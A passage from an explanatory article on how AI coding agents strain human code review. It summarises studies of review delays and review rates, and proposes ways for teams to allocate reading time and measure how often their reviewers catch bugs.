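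Less reassuringly, He and colleagues also found that, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used agents to clear a backlog of old bugs or to repair new ones, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell these apart. They also sorted changes mainly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles, which could account for some of the difference.

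This evidence also doesn't show that lighter review did damage. The company may have let its safest changes through without human review, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. To isolate the effect of human review, the company would have had to choose at random which changes a person reviewed and count the later bugs in each group.

### Longer waits at 700 companies

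Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard studied more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used differences in when companies adopted AI tools to compare the companies before and after adoption.

UA.News' *Study* reports that after companies introduced agents, the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49%. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests in which they asked for changes nearly doubled. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* instead gives 49% as the increase in comments. This looks like a mistake, because the same article reports that the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, an increase of 49%.

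It may seem odd that 23% more pull requests could cause so much delay, especially since the share of employees who took part in reviews rose by 14%. If the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests. But waiting times rise steeply when people are close to the limit of what they can handle. In a simple queue,

average time = time to handle one change ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

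If reviewers had been using 80% of their capacity, 8% more work would take them to about 86%, and the average time would rise by more than 40%. The 80% is an assumption, and the extra comments also took time. Under the same formula, letting a small share of changes skip human review can shorten a queue a great deal, which makes skipping review attractive whether or not it is safe.

Companies in this study seem to have responded with more human review, whereas the company with the doubling target relied more on automation. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that by March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI review, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments and carried out 10.8% of the reviews.

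The Harvard figures don't show whether reviewers caught a larger share of the bugs. More requests for changes could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the code was worse. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed tasks, which fits the idea that review had become the bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 working paper, found a similar pattern, with commits rising 180% but the number of projects rising only 50%. Testing, design decisions and a shortage of useful work could all contribute to these gaps.

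Earlier results on speed were different. Jellyfish, which supplied the Harvard data and sells software for tracking engineering work, described a preliminary version of the study with 500 companies. It reported then that pull requests were moving faster in its own data and that code quality did not seem to be suffering. That account covered AI coding tools in general, while the later figures are only for agents, so a move from assistants to agents could explain the change.

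Agents' pull requests may also wait because nobody feels responsible for them. LinearB, another company that sells tools for software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests and found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* describes the lack of a clear owner as a main problem. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's.

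### Who counts as a reviewer

Estimates of how often people review agents' work depend heavily on definitions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. People left a recorded comment on 15.9% of them, AI reviewers alone commented on another 22.7%, and the remaining 61.4% had no recorded review.

Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. Under that rule, the human review rate at the company studied by He and colleagues would have fallen from 39% to 21% instead of from 89% to 68%.

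The 15.9% also depends on which projects were sampled. In projects where the sample included pull requests by both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. In the other projects, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests, but the sample had none by people for comparison. So the 15.9% doesn't show that reviewers neglect agents' work in particular.

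In these reviews, 25.9% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the code closely or after seeing only a warning, so a count of human comments overstates how much people evaluated the code.

Studies also differ on how review is changing over time, though their findings are compatible. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers became less critical with experience. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell to about 14%, close to the share for people's changes. They think people were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to treat it like anyone else's.

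At the company with the doubling target, human review became less common as agents' work increased, the opposite of what happened in the open-source projects. One possible reason is that agents wrote about 90% of the company's changes by the end, leaving so few others that it could no longer treat agents' changes like the rest.

Even a comparison at a single moment can reverse. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result is partly its author and partly its reviewer. Suppose we have 100 pull requests of each kind, with these invented numbers:

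| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another person reviewed it | 45 | 65 |
| Only the developer who invoked the agent read it | 40 | Not applicable |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 35 |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, people reviewed 85% of pull requests from agents and 65% of those from humans. If that developer counts as the author, the figure for agents falls to 45%.

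When 14% of both handwritten and agent-written changes merge without human review, the two groups haven't had equal scrutiny. A person who writes a change by hand has read it and understood it well enough to write it, but an agent's change may not have been read by anyone. Counting how many people have read the code, including whoever wrote it, would account for this difference.

### What practitioners think is happening

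Agarwal and colleagues based their theory on programmers' own writing because records of pull requests couldn't explain these trends. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to label passages in a random sample of 3,100. They then developed the theory from these labels, largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links between them. Their main claim is that whether agents make software better or worse depends on team members' expertise and on how the team organises review.

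The factors include review load, review depth, code quality, reviewers' skill and comprehension debt, which builds up when a team merges code that nobody has tried to understand. Practitioners worry that these factors could reinforce one another. For example, an overloaded reviewer might approve a new payment module without working out how it handles refunds. When an agent changes the refund code a month later, the reviewer has less knowledge to judge the change with, so they take longer or approve it on trust again. If a team keeps time for reading, each review might instead make the next one easier.

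The theory is based on beliefs rather than measurements, and a claim can appear in hundreds of posts because it is easy to repeat, whether or not it is true. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, include vendor marketing, and may be partly written by language models. They also note that another team could have defined the factors and links differently.

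Teams can still use the theory to decide what to measure. For example, a team worried about comprehension debt could pick a few changes from last month and ask the people who approved them to explain how the code works.

### Four ways to share out the reading

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team gets 300 changes a week and has 60 hours to review them. Sixty of the changes are risky, perhaps because they affect payments or permissions, and together contain 40 bad edits. The other 240 contain another 40. A reviewer finds half of the bad edits in a change in 30 minutes, and a quarter in 12 minutes.

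| Rule | Changes read | Found in risky changes | Found in the others | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 300, for 12 minutes each | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Read the risky ones first | 120, for 30 minutes each | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| The same, but 15 risky changes look safe | 120, for 30 minutes each | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Read a random sample | 120, for 30 minutes each | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If reviewers read everything, nobody has to predict where the bugs are, somebody is answerable for every change, and knowledge of the code spreads through the team. But when the number of changes grows and the reviewers' hours don't, they have to read faster. In this example, reading everything beats a random sample only if the 12-minute reading finds more than 20% of the bad edits. If the rule is failing, the queue gets longer or reviewers approve changes faster than anyone could read them, for example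 approving a 600-line change two minutes after opening it. They may also approve more changes without commenting.

Reviewers who choose what to read by risk spend their time where mistakes would do the most harm. How much a team can leave unread depends on its situation. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application have different problems to solve.

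This approach goes wrong when a dangerous change looks harmless, like the one-line edit to the default length of a pause. A team that judges risk from the agent's description will also repeat the agent's misunderstandings. It is safer to have a script check which files changed, how much other code uses them, and whether the agent edited tests or type declarations. The sign of failure is a serious bug that the team traces to a change it classed as safe.

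Random sampling finds the fewest bad edits in the example, but it is the only one of these rules that gives a fair estimate of how many remain in the changes nobody read. That estimate is weak for rare mistakes, as the previous section showed. The sample can look clean every week until an unread change deletes customers' data. Sampling alone therefore suits code in which no single mistake would do serious harm.

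The remaining option is to let an AI reviewer approve the changes that people don't read. It can read every line at any hour, and in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. In the second row of the table, people leave 180 changes unread, and those changes contain 30 bad edits. An AI reviewer that found 60% of those edits would catch 18 more.

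But a team can have an AI reviewer comment on every change without letting it approve any. The 18 extra catches are a reason to run the AI reviewer whichever rule the team follows, but they don't make the remaining 12 bad edits acceptable. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misread the task the same way both times.

Zhong and colleagues found some evidence against relying on AI review. Across 207 open-source projects, no combination of human and AI reviewers did consistently better than people alone on both speed and quality, and most combinations had more warning signs of poor review. However, one warning sign was the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews every pull request will always produce this warning sign, so part of the result comes from how the study measured quality.

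When the AI wrongly approves a change, the team may not notice until something breaks, because no person has looked at the code. To catch these mistakes earlier, people have to review a random sample of the changes the AI approved.

These rules work best together. In the second row of the table, reviewers have time for 60 changes besides the risky ones. If the team chooses those 60 at random, reviewing them also serves as a check on the changes left to the AI reviewer and on the team's judgement of risk. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can merge without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read.

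A team can also reduce what reaches the review queue by limiting how many pull requests an agent may have open and by requiring whoever started the agent to read the change before asking a colleague to. That person knows what the task was and becomes the change's owner.

### Measuring a team's own detection rate

A team can measure how many bad edits its reviewers catch by planting some in practice changes. The organiser first needs the reviewers' consent. Reviewers should know that some changes over the next few months will be exercises, but not which ones, and that managers won't use the results to judge them. Each practice change needs a block that prevents it from merging even after approval, and the organiser should reveal the bad edit as soon as the review ends.

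The team's own past bugs are good ones to plant, because they are the kind that occur in its code. The organiser can recreate the change that introduced an old bug and give it to people who didn't work on the fix. Every planted bug should pass the type checker and the existing tests, since reviewers rarely have to find bugs that those checks catch. The organiser should also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to every line. People who know that exercises are coming may read more carefully than usual, so the results probably overstate slightly what they normally catch.

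Small teams can only roughly estimate the share of bugs their reviewers catch. If ten reviewers each review code with six planted bugs, they have 60 chances to catch one. If they catch 30, the detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%, or somewhat wider because reviewers differ in skill and bugs differ in difficulty.

To test the effect of size, the organiser can put the same bug in a 100-line change and an 800-line change, and randomly assign reviewers to one or the other. The extra 700 lines should be real code of the kind the team writes. With 30 chances to catch a bug at each size, the catch rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out from random variation. That is as large as the gap for the discount error in the Fregnan experiment. Reliably detecting a 15-point difference would take about 170 chances at each size, so most teams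 would have to collect results for a year or more, or pool them with other teams.

Comparing languages is harder, because a team's Python and Rust code usually differ in purpose, age and authors. A team that uses both JavaScript and TypeScript can make a fairer comparison by preparing the same change in each, with a planted bug that the TypeScript compiler accepts. This would test whether types help reviewers find bugs that the compiler doesn't catch.

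The team can also trace real bugs. Whoever fixes a bug identifies the change that introduced it and records that change's size and language, whether an agent wrote it, and whether a person reviewed it and, if so, left comments. Tracing a few dozen bugs by hand is practical and avoids many of the errors of an automatic procedure such as SZZ. The team should count each bug in the month when the faulty change merged, so that growth in the number of changes doesn't dilute the rate, and allow the same length of time for bugs to surface in each month's changes.

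Traced bugs are more informative if the team also logs the bugs that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers caught 30 bugs in a month's changes, and another 20 were found within six months of merging. Reviewers caught 60% of the known bugs, but their true detection rate is lower if other bugs are still hidden. If the same reviewers find only 40% of the planted bugs, and these are about as hard to spot as real ones, the month's changes contained about 75 bugs (30 ÷ 0.4). About 25 of them are still in the code (75 − 30 − 20).
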